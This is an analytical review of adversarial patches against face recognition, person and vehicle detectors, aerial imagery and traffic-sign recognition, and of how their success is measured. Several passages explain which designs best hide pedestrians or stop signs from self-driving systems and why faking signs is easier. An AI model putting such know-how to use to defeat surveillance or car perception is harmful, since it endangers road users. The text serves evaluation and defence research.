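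In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) show how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. They made one grey forehead patch meant to work for any wearer, using only similarity scores from the model ArcFace, and then tested it on FaceNet, which they had not used to make the patch. In digital tests on a standard set of faces, an attack counted as successful if the similarity between two photographs of the same person fell below the model's threshold.

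| What covers the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The optimised pattern accounts for almost all of the patch's effect on ArcFace, the model it came from, but for perhaps a fifth of its effect on FaceNet, the unseen model. A piece of another person's forehead, with no optimisation, was nearly as effective on FaceNet. The last row alone therefore overstates how well the pattern transferred, because it shows only that the patch worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace.

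In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, once indoors and once in daylight. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, depending on the light and on which database of other faces the system searched. The share of misidentified frames is a better measure for some goals than for others. An impersonator at a door may need to fool the system in only one frame, whereas a person who wants to walk past a surveillance camera has to fool it in nearly all of them. ArcFace still recognised the wearers in about a third of frames, and a minute of video contains hundreds of frames.

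In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used stripes and chevrons painted on the face instead of a patch, and tested them on a larger group, with 20 people and 1,120 photographs. The patterns were highly effective against convolutional face recognisers but gave mixed results against transformers. The effect was stronger in simulation than on real faces, but the simulations mostly ranked the patterns and models correctly, so simulation is more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one will work.

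One of their simulated results also shows that an attack optimised for a different model can be stronger than one optimised for the target. Their best unrestricted chevron pattern for TransFace, a transformer, reduced its accuracy to 46.6%, but a pattern they had optimised on FaceNet, a convolutional network, reduced it to 36.4%. The search on TransFace had evidently missed a stronger pattern. Testers with full access to a model should therefore also try patches from other models, and report the lowest accuracy any patch produces.

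## Hiding a person or vehicle from an object detector

In a hiding attack, the attacker tries to keep an object detector from detecting a person or vehicle at all, whereas someone who defeats face recognition is usually still detected as a person. The attacker may be an intruder who wants to avoid an alarm, a driver who does not want a camera network to log the car, or someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a pedestrian.

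### The printed patch of 2019

Early hiding attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look much the same. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried the harder case of people, who differ in clothing, size and pose. Their patch was a printed square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body. It targeted YOLOv2, a detector that gives each candidate box an objectness score for how likely it is to contain any object, and class scores for what the object is likely to be.

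"Fooling automated surveillance cameras" (Thys et al., 2019) optimised some patches to lower the objectness score, others the "person" score, and others the product of the two. It then pasted each patch onto the people in the Inria test set of pedestrian photographs and measured recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise | 87.1% | 12.9% |
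| Lowers the class score | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The first row is 100% because Thys and colleagues took YOLOv2's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers. The test therefore leaves out anyone the detector missed before the attack. Random noise is the control, and its result suggests that covering part of the body accounts for about 13 percentage points of the 73.5-point drop.

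Patches that lowered the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, which lowered the product of the class and objectness scores, came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" score exceeded its "person" score. That would avoid triggering an alarm that responds only to people, but the detector would still register an object there.

Thys and colleagues present recall as the share of a surveillance system's alarms that would still go off. This measure suits their attacker because it uses one fixed threshold, as a real alarm does. However, they measured it only on photographs with the patch pasted in. They also filmed people holding the printed patch and report that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

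### When a detected person counts as missed

Most later studies score hiding patches by the fall in mAP, and some also report an ASR based on the same box-matching rule. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that both measures exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. Their ASR is

ASR = 1 − TP / N

where N is the number of people the detector found before the attack, and TP is the number who still have a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 afterwards. An attack therefore succeeds on a person whenever no box fits well enough, even if the detector has plainly registered that someone is there.

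Suppose a person's original box is 60 pixels wide and 180 high. Under attack, the detector draws one box around the top 80 pixels, which contain the head and chest. The IoU is 80/180, or 0.44, so the tester records a missed person and a false detection. If the detector instead draws three boxes of equal height, stacked to cover the whole body, each has an IoU of 0.33. The tester then records one missed person and three false detections, and if this is the only person in the test, AP is zero.

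Cao and colleagues argue that in both cases a self-driving car would still slow down or stop. They show examples in which mAP falls to nearly zero even though every person is at least partly detected.

They attribute these leftover boxes to how a detector produces its output. It generates many overlapping candidate boxes, discards those with low confidence, and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box in a cluster and removes its near-duplicates. If a patch lowers the confidence of the well-fitting box, a worse one with moderate confidence may remain in its place. An attack that only lowers confidence can thus greatly reduce mAP but leave the person partly detected.

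Some attacks also displace boxes deliberately. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) optimises a patch to lower confidence, shift boxes away from the person and disrupt non-maximum suppression. Under mAP or a box-matching ASR, a moved box counts the same as a missing one, so a tester cannot tell from either score whether such a patch hides people or only shifts their boxes.

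It is still an assumption that the car would brake, because Cao and colleagues tested detectors and not a car's driving software. A poorly fitting box could also mislead a car in other ways. For example, if the software estimates distance from the height of a person's box, a box 80 pixels high instead of 180 would make the person seem more than twice as far away.

### Practical Attack Success Rate

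Cao and colleagues propose a replacement, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), which they define in three steps:

hidden(b) = 1 if IoU(b, d) = 0 for every predicted box d, and 0 otherwise

success(x) = 1 if hidden(b) = 1 for at least one person's box b in image x, and 0 otherwise

PASR = (1/T) · Σ success(x)

The first line counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the original box. In the example above, the person is visible under both forms of the attack. The second line counts the attack on an image as successful if anyone in the image is hidden. The third averages this result over the T test images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack.

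They justify the second step on safety grounds, because a car that misses one pedestrian may hit that pedestrian, however many others it detects. They also cite FMVSS 127, a US rule on automatic emergency braking that requires a 100% pass rate in its test. But that test concerns how a car responds to someone it might hit, while PASR gives the same weight to a hidden person on the far pavement as to one in front of the car.

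### Eleven detectors and nine datasets

Cao and colleagues evaluated patches on nine datasets and 11 detectors, including several versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETRv2. Two of the datasets, Inria and COCO, contain everyday photographs of people, and their images are typically about 600 pixels wide. The other seven contain driving scenes at least 1,200 pixels wide, in which pedestrians usually fill a much smaller part of the image. The attacker could optimise a patch on only one detector and only on Inria, so nearly all the tests were transfer attacks.

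Cao and colleagues used T-SEA as their baseline. Huang and colleagues published this method in 2023 to make patches transfer to other detectors when the attacker has only one to work with. It randomly varies the training images, the detector and the patch during optimisation, so that the patch is less specific to that detector. Cao and colleagues also tested their own attack, P3A, which uses the same approach but is designed to reduce both confidence and overlap. When they tried to reduce overlap alone, the IoU fell only to about 0.6 and the person remained detectable.

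The table shows results on YOLOv3 for patches built on YOLOv2, averaged over every dataset except Inria. A lower mAP or a higher ASR or PASR means a stronger attack.

| Patch | mAP | ASR (no box with IoU of 0.5 or more) | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 87.61 | 12.09% | 16.99% |
| Thys and colleagues | 78.53 | 20.77% | 26.79% |
| T-shirt pattern (Xu and colleagues, 2020) | 66.76 | 32.57% | 39.76% |
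| T-SEA | 32.22 | 52.28% | 36.16% |
| P3A | 16.45 | 67.40% | 50.24% |

T-SEA is far stronger than the T-shirt pattern by mAP and ASR, but slightly weaker by PASR. It also ranks first by both mAP and ASR among the 13 earlier attacks that Cao and colleagues compared on YOLOv3, but ninth by PASR. Much of its apparent lead must therefore come from people who still had a detection box touching them, or from the way PASR counts images.

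The random pattern's PASR ranged from 16% to 23% across eight detectors, so a PASR of 20% may show no adversarial effect. On YOLOv3, T-SEA's PASR of 36.16% is about 19 points above the random pattern's.

The patch of Thys and colleagues also did much worse here than in its original test. Even on YOLOv2, the detector it was designed for, its ASR was 21.87%, compared with 17.13% for the random pattern. In the original test, 73.5% of people went undetected with the patch, compared with 12.9% with random noise. The tests used different photographs and slightly different success conditions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a patch optimised on large, full-length pedestrians may do little to hide small, distant ones in driving scenes.

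### Counting people and counting images

PASR is stricter than ASR for each person but looser for each image. It counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them, while ASR requires that no box reach an IoU of 0.5 with them. But one hidden person is enough for PASR to count the whole image as a success.

Suppose two images each show three people wearing the patch. In the first, the detector misses one person completely and draws accurate boxes around the other two. In the second, it draws only a badly fitting box around each person's upper body.

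| | People missed under ASR | People with no box touching them | Counts towards PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Second image | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |

For the first image alone, ASR is 33% and PASR is 100%. For the second, ASR is 100% and PASR is zero. Over a whole dataset, PASR can be higher or lower than ASR, depending on the mix of such images.

Cao and colleagues' results include both cases. A P3A patch built on SSD, another detector, and tested on YOLOv3-tiny had a PASR of 85.67% and an ASR of 84.06%. Every person who counts as hidden under PASR also counts as missed under ASR, so PASR can be higher only because it counts images instead of people. The same happened with the random pattern on YOLOv3, which had a PASR of 17% and an ASR of 12%.

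A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If each of n people in an image vanishes independently with probability q, the chance that at least one vanishes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 6% and there are three people, this is already 17%. If q is 20%, it rises from 20% for one person to 49% for three and 89% for ten. The same patch on the same detector will therefore tend to have a higher PASR on a busy street than on an empty road.

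The results depend on the dataset. P3A patches built on SSD and tested on seven other detectors had an average PASR of 31.09% on Inria, below the average ASR of 36.42%. On the driving dataset bdd100k, the average PASR was 76.98%, above the average ASR of 69.96%. People appear large in Inria images, so even an inaccurate box is likely to touch them. Small pedestrians are easier to miss entirely, and a street scene may contain several. A tester could separate the two effects by also reporting the share of people whom no box touches.

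Even for one person, the zero-overlap rule is imperfect because, as defined, it ignores the label of the overlapping box and whom the box belongs to. In a crowd, a box around a neighbour may overlap someone the detector missed, and that person will count as visible under PASR. A patch that scatters false boxes across the image could lower its PASR in the same way. A tester who wants to know whether a car has enough warning might instead require that a box labelled "person" cover a minimum share of the body.

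### An attacker who wants to avoid surveillance

PASR is a poor measure of whether an intruder can hide. In Cao and colleagues' digital tests, every person in the image wears the patch, and the attack counts as a success if any of them disappears from the detector's output. An intruder gains nothing from someone else's disappearance, so the tester must track only the person wearing the patch.

Like someone dodging face recognition on video, an intruder must escape detection in nearly every frame. Suppose a patch works as well as the best one from Thys and colleagues, and the detector misses its wearer in 73.5% of images. If ten frames were independent, the chance of escaping in all ten would be 0.735¹⁰, or about 5%. But successive frames are not independent, because they share much the same light, pose and distance, so the true chance could be much higher. A system may also wait for several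 detections before it raises an alarm. Since the rate for single images doesn't determine how often an intruder escapes, a tester should record complete walks past the camera and count those that set off no alarm.

A badly fitting box labelled "person" still sets off the alarm, so PASR's zero-overlap rule correctly counts the attack as a failure, while a box-matching ASR overstates its success. But PASR as defined would also count the attack as a failure if the detector relabelled the intruder as a teddy bear, because a box would still cover the whole body. This attacker would have succeeded, since the alarm would stay silent.

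Cao and colleagues' physical test comes closer to measuring continuous invisibility. They filmed a person from a car approaching at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away, and measured the longest unbroken period when the detector did not find the person at all. The person stood still with a patch on a sheet of A4 paper attached to their chest. When they held a blank sheet instead, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9.

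| Patch | Longest period undetected |
|---|---|
| NAP (Hu and colleagues, 2021) | 0.17 s |
| T-SEA | 0.30 s |
| Thys and colleagues | 0.40 s |
| P3A | 2.30 s |

P3A is the strongest here, and the detection gap of over two seconds covered the last four metres before the car reached the person. But at a steady 7 km/h the whole approach takes about ten seconds, so the detector must have found the person several times before the gap began, and an intruder would have failed to stay hidden. Whether a car would have stopped depends on the rest of the vehicle as well as the detector.

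The gap in seconds also depends on the car's speed. A car at 50 km/h covers four metres in 0.3 seconds, and a slower car covers less, so a distance would be easier to compare between tests. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control the light, the background or the relative position of car and pedestrian, so small differences, such as 0.30 versus 0.40 seconds, mean little.

### Falling confidence in aerial images

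Studies of aerial images often measure a hiding attack by how far the detector's confidence falls. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on overhead photographs. They put printed patches on car roofs or strips on the ground around the cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres. They considered average precision and ASR hard to interpret for this purpose, so they defined measures based on the objectness score.

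For digital tests, they use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR):

AORR = average of (s − s′) / s

Here s is a car's score in the original image and s′ is its score in the same image with the patch. A higher AORR means a stronger attack. In a physical test there is no identical frame without the patch, so they compare averages from separate recordings. The objectness score ratio (OSR) is

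OSR = (average score with the patch) / (average score without it)

and a lower OSR means a stronger attack.

On the drone's car park images, the best roof patch had an AORR of 0.878 in digital tests. Random patterns of the same size reached 0.513, so more than half of the reduction may have nothing to do with the optimised pattern. In the physical tests, OSR for roof patches ranged from 0.197 to 0.746. Three cars in the car park had values of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. The first was blue and in the shade, and the others were grey and white and in the sun, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from the car and how much from the light.

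A patch hides an object only if it lowers the object's score below the threshold at which the system accepts a box. With a threshold of 0.5, a car whose score falls 42%, from 0.95 to 0.55, is still detected, while a car whose score falls only 18%, from 0.55 to 0.45, is not. If the white car in the car park had an average score of 0.9 without the patch, an OSR of 0.746 would leave it with an average of 0.67, well above 0.5.

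An average can also hide how the score varies over time. Suppose two cars both score 0.9 in every frame without a patch and have an OSR of 0.5 with a patch.

| Scores with the patch | Detected at a threshold of 0.5 | Detected at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 in every frame | 0% of frames | 100% of frames |
| 0.90 in half the frames, 0 in the rest | 50% of frames | 50% of frames |

The first car is always hidden or never hidden, depending on the threshold the operator chooses. This choice matters in practice. In Du and colleagues' examples, patches on the roofs of two cars lowered their scores from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. The detector misses both cars at a threshold of 0.5 but detects both at 0.3.

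Du and colleagues therefore also report a normalised detection rate: the share of frames that score at or above a given threshold with the patch, divided by the share that do so without it. Of their measures, this is the most useful for finding out whether a car disappears, because they plot it over a range of thresholds and an operator can read off the rate at the threshold their own system uses. AORR and OSR are more useful for measuring how much safety margin a patch removes. A car whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.55 is still detected at a threshold of 0.5, for example, but worse light or a longer distance may then be enough to hide it.

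In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report both mAP and AORR for similar patches. They optimised some patches on images with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light, and others on images without these effects. The results below are from test images without added weather.

| Patch | mAP | AORR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22 | – |
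| On the roof, random pattern | 20.01 | 29.06% |
| On the roof, optimised without weather | 5.98 | 72.59% |
| On the roof, optimised with weather | 4.10 | 53.76% |
| Around the car, random pattern | 27.28 | 20.65% |
| Around the car, optimised without weather | 7.46 | 85.51% |
| Around the car, optimised with weather | 4.93 | 79.37% |

mAP and AORR agree when Woo and Lee compare optimised patches with random ones, but not when they compare optimised patches with each other, although they call the measures consistent. The roof patch optimised with simulated weather is the strongest of all by mAP and the weakest optimised patch by AORR. Woo and Lee conclude from AORR that simulating weather does not help the attacker, but by mAP it made the attack stronger on the roof, around the car and in a third layout with strips on only two sides.

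They prefer AORR because thresholds, non-maximum suppression and shifts in a box's position can all affect mAP. But an operator's system also applies a threshold and non-maximum suppression, so a measure that leaves them out cannot show what the operator would see. Their table of physical results repeats figures they cite from Du and colleagues, so it is not a second measurement.

### One drive past a camera

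The security researcher Bill Swearingen first publicly tested noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. The project uses computer-generated patterns to hide people and vehicles from detection software. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, which reads number plates and identifies vehicles. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective."

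The attacker can alter an unusually large area here, since the pattern covers a whole car. The camera still records the car, but the pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising it as a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the software did not recognise it.

Several news outlets reported the demonstration, but the evidence for its result is thin. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, noted that the demonstration consisted of one test on one Flock camera, and that no independent audit of the system's output, raw logs or complete video had appeared by the time of its report. Caradisiac's *Ce hacker a trouvé comment rendre une Toyota Yaris presque invisible* called the demonstration promising but limited to a single public trial. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) said that the Yaris had passed a demo and that the project's literature gave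 few technical details.

Swearingen also claims that he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried. According to TechSpot, a model repeatedly tests a pattern on detection software and adjusts the pattern. Most of the 31 million tests are therefore presumably steps in the search for a pattern, which cannot show how often a finished pattern works on a real car. Centrum.cz reports that, by the project's own account, no single pattern defeats all 11 algorithms.

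The results on the 11 algorithms do not show that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras or devices running Clearview AI, although Jalopnik infers that they can. Even if those products use some of the same open-source software, a company may have retrained the model or added other checks, so an attack on the product is a transfer attack that needs its own test.

The demonstration also needs a control, because these systems can fail without any attack. Jalopnik mentions that the town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, although reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car. If a camera missed one ordinary car in ten, an unwrapped Yaris would go undetected in a single test 10% of the time.

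Even with a perfect control, one success in one attempt gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. Twenty successes in twenty independent passes would raise the lower limit to 83%, but only for that camera, pattern and range of conditions. The tester would also need to decide whether success means that the system creates no vehicle record, fails to read the plate, or returns nothing when an officer later searches for the car.

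## Hiding or faking a traffic sign in front of a car

A car photographs a stop sign many times as it approaches, and its software acts on the whole series of images. An attacker who wants the car to run past the stop line, or to brake for a sign that isn't there, must therefore defeat more than the detector. System-level success is judged by what the whole system does, such as whether the car passes the stop line, rather than by one model's output. The rate of system-level success can differ greatly from the share of frames in which a patch works.

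### From a detection to the brakes

In a typical self-driving system, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links each object's boxes from successive frames into a track. The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found the object in several frames in a row, and deletes the track only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, sets these thresholds to four and six frames. A planner then uses the tracked objects to decide where the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes.

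A sign that is already being tracked can thus stay tracked through a few missed frames. But a detection can also come too late to be useful. A car at speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The table gives this distance for hard braking at 6.0 m/s² and gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², excluding reaction time.

| Speed | Hard braking | Gentler braking |
|---|---|---|
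| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

To make the car miss its stop, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden from the point where the detector could first find it until the point where the car must start braking. Hiding the sign after that is too late, unless the tracker loses the sign and the car stops braking.

### High success per frame, no missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published hiding attacks on stop signs would make a car pass the stop line. They paired three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) with four detectors. They printed full-size signs with the patches, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then removed the detector's stop-sign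 boxes at the measured rates and let the rest of the system drive the car.

The ASR below is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine ranges. A violation is a run in which the car went past the stop line. There were ten runs at each speed.

| Attack and detector | ASR per frame | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
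| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

In every case the tracker had detected the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. Most of the attack's successes happened further away, where the car still had plenty of time to stop.

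Many of those successes weren't due to the patch either. YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, yet the average includes five distance ranges beyond that distance. By the same calculation, an ordinary sign has an ASR of 66.4%, only about five points below the RP2 sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. For YOLOv5, the ASR is 26.0% for the ordinary sign and 41.0% for the attacked one. Tests that report a per-frame ASR for distant signs therefore need an ordinary sign as a control, just as tests of patches that hide people need a person without the patch.

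Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues also limit a later comparison to cases where the car always stopped at an ordinary sign, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. These omissions seem inconsistent with their first table, which lists no violations for ordinary signs at any speed, so the result is most reliable for the speeds they kept.

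This result also depends on hard braking. A further test of FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph varied the tracker's settings and the car's deceleration. With braking at 6.0 m/s², the original attack caused no violations under any of three tracker settings. At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system. Based on the braking distances above, this may be because a car braking more gently has to start about 36 metres away, where the patch nearly always works. But YOLOv5 found even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, and the comparison includes no runs with an ordinary sign, so some of these violations might have happened without the patch.

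### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, calling the result SysAdv, and changed the distribution of sign sizes over which EOT optimises the patch. A car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small, because the sign's size in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. Earlier attackers had treated all sizes in a range as equally likely, but Wang, Luo and colleagues weighted them by how often they would appear. They also restricted the range to sizes seen at distances where a missed detection could affect whether the car stops in time.

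The effect is clearest for FTE on YOLOv5. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the line. The original patch let the detector find the sign in most frames just before that point, whereas the redesigned patch hid it almost completely. Violations at this speed rose from no runs to all ten. The next table gives the results for all three redesigned attacks, with a dash for speeds the comparison omits.

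| Attack and detector | ASR per frame, original | ASR per frame, redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from zero by about 70 percentage points on average. The weighting alone raised it by 20 points, and the restricted range alone by 28. The 10% rate for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required a further adjustment to the patch, without which the rate stayed at zero.

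Ranking by per-frame ASR puts some of these attacks in the wrong order. The original RP2 attack had an ASR of 71.2% and caused no violation, while the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had an ASR of 62.3% and made the car disobey the sign in every run at 35 mph. The speeds and detectors differed, but the main reason for the different outcomes is where along the road the detector missed the sign.

The result for stop signs doesn't hold for every object. Wang, Luo and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt, adding the patches digitally to real video. The original T-shirt attack led to collisions in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and a redesigned version in about 82%. Older hiding attacks can therefore have system-level effects, at least in simulation.

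### What random dropping leaves out

The simulator reproduced the measured miss rates but not the order in which misses occur. If a patch worked in 60% of frames in some distance range, the simulator dropped each detection there with 60% probability, independently of other frames. On a real road, misses tend to come in runs because successive frames are not independent.

This matters because the tracker counts consecutive frames. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 60%, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the six frames always succeed or fail together, it is 60%. Random dropping therefore makes the tracker delete signs less often. It also makes the tracker start tracks less often, since the chance of four detections in a row is 0.4⁴, or about 3%, compared with 40% if the frames succeed or fail together. One error favours the car and the other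 favours the attacker, so the direction of the overall error isn't obvious.

Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would partly solve the problem. The simulation also omits any effect of the patch other than removing the correct box, such as moving it or changing its label. The recordings were made with a phone camera on sunny days, and the simulated system doesn't check its camera against a map or another sensor. Wang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real self-driving systems remains unclear. They designed the attacks with full knowledge of each detector, so their redesigned patches show what a well-informed attacker might achieve.

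### Tests with real cars

Testers have been able to run this kind of test on production cars for years, though they normally see only the car's final output. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car around a test track in Israel, past speed-limit signs they had altered with grey markings across the sign rather than a confined patch. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

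That 40% is a share of carefully selected signs. Morgulis and colleagues made about 1,500 designs, tested them on a different classifier by showing them on a television screen, and kept only the most successful for further selection by hand. (They also call their measure for this step PASR, but it is unrelated to the Practical Attack Success Rate for hidden pedestrians.) An attacker can select signs in the same way, but the figure doesn't measure how often a randomly chosen altered sign would work.

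Their success condition also suits only some attackers. They counted both a wrong speed limit and a fault that froze the recognition system for about a minute as successes. If the car didn't react to the sign at all, they counted the attack as a failure, reasoning that ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. An attacker who wants to hide a speed limit would count that result as a success.

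The largest test of commercial cars appeared in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2025). It covered four car models from leading US brands. The researchers used the same three hiding attacks as the simulation study, because these had already transferred between models in physical tests, and built the patches using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They counted an attack as successful unless the car displayed the sign correctly.

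Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Two out of 30 is 6.67%, so the other two combinations must have worked every time, and the mean describes neither them nor the 28 failures well. The sign recognition of the cars in those two combinations was more vulnerable than the academic models to the same kind of transfer attack.

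Part of the gap between 6.67% and 51.6% must come from the change of target, because patches often work less well on a model they weren't designed for. The success conditions also differ, since earlier work mostly counted individual frames, while a car that recognises a sign once may continue to display it.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the commercial systems have a memory for signs, which they call spatial memorisation. They showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. They conclude that once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has finished responding.

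Building a car this way makes sense because a stop sign doesn't move, and a car may lose sight of it before reaching the line. The tracker in the earlier simulation kept signs for a much shorter time. Even at its most persistent setting, it deleted a sign after 40 missed frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second.

Such a memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. An attacker hiding a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it, because one detection undoes all the earlier misses. Faking a sign requires success at only one such moment, after which the car stores the fake sign. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, told UC Irvine (2025) that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected."

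To model this, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the road into sections and measure the attack's success in each. They then divide the same road into memorisation segments of length v·t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a detected sign. A road of length d therefore contains m = d/(v·t) such segments. For hiding, the attack must succeed in all of them, and for faking, in at least one. If the segments are independent, these two rules give:

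hiding success = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

faking success = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

Here hⱼ is the probability that the attack hides the sign throughout segment j, and aⱼ is the probability that the car detects a false sign there for long enough to memorise it.

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five segments, hiding the sign in all five succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Faking a sign fails only if all five attempts fail, which also has a probability of 3.1%, so it succeeds 96.9% of the time. A per-frame average would be 50% for both attacks.

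The car's speed also affects both attacks. If a sign is visible over 30 metres, the car travels at 10 m/s and the memorisation time is half a second, there are six segments. A hiding attack with an 80% probability of success in each segment succeeds in all six 26% of the time. At twice the speed there are only three segments, and if the probabilities stay the same, success rises to 51%. Faking becomes harder at the higher speed because the attacker has fewer chances. Manufacturers face a similar trade-off when setting the memorisation time. A longer time protects against brief false detections but gives the car fewer opportunities to memorise a real sign.

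### When the moments are correlated

The five segments usually won't be independent. A patch that reflects the sun during one segment will probably reflect it during the next. In the table, the average success in each segment stays at 50%, and only the relationship between segments changes.

| Relation between the five segments | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 96.9% |
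| 90% in each segment on half the approaches, 10% on the other half | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the attacker's success rate per segment might be 0.9 on half of the approaches and 0.1 on the other half, depending on the light. Within each half the segments are independent, so hiding succeeds with probability (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2. This is more than nine times the rate for fully independent segments, although the average success rate per segment is the same. Assuming independence can therefore make a car look much safer against hiding than it is, and more vulnerable to faking.

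Whatever the correlation between segments, hiding can't succeed more often overall than it does in its worst segment, and faking can't succeed less often than it does in its best. So if both attacks have the same success rate in each segment, hiding is never easier than faking. Wang, Xie and colleagues give the example of a road with two segments, where an attack always fails in one and always succeeds in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but at system level hiding succeeds 0% of the time and faking 100%.

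The original FTE patch on YOLOv5 is close to this example, since it hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 metres but in almost none between 5 and 20 metres. Against a car with a lasting memory, such a patch would nearly always fail the dashboard test, because the car would display the sign before passing it.

The car might still run past the stop line, though. A car travelling at 35 mph that first detects the sign 10 metres before the line displays it correctly, so the attack counts as a failure in the dashboard test. But even with hard braking, the car crosses the line at about 25 mph, which meets the simulation study's condition for a successful attack. An attacker who wants the car to miss its stop only has to hide the sign until the car is too close to stop in time. If the last two of the five independent segments above come after that point, the hiding rate rises from 3.1% to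 0.5³, or 12.5%.

A report of "system-level success" therefore has to state what counts as success, just as a report of ASR does. If a car only displays signs to a human driver, the display is the relevant output, but if it stops by itself, a tester has to record whether and where it stops.

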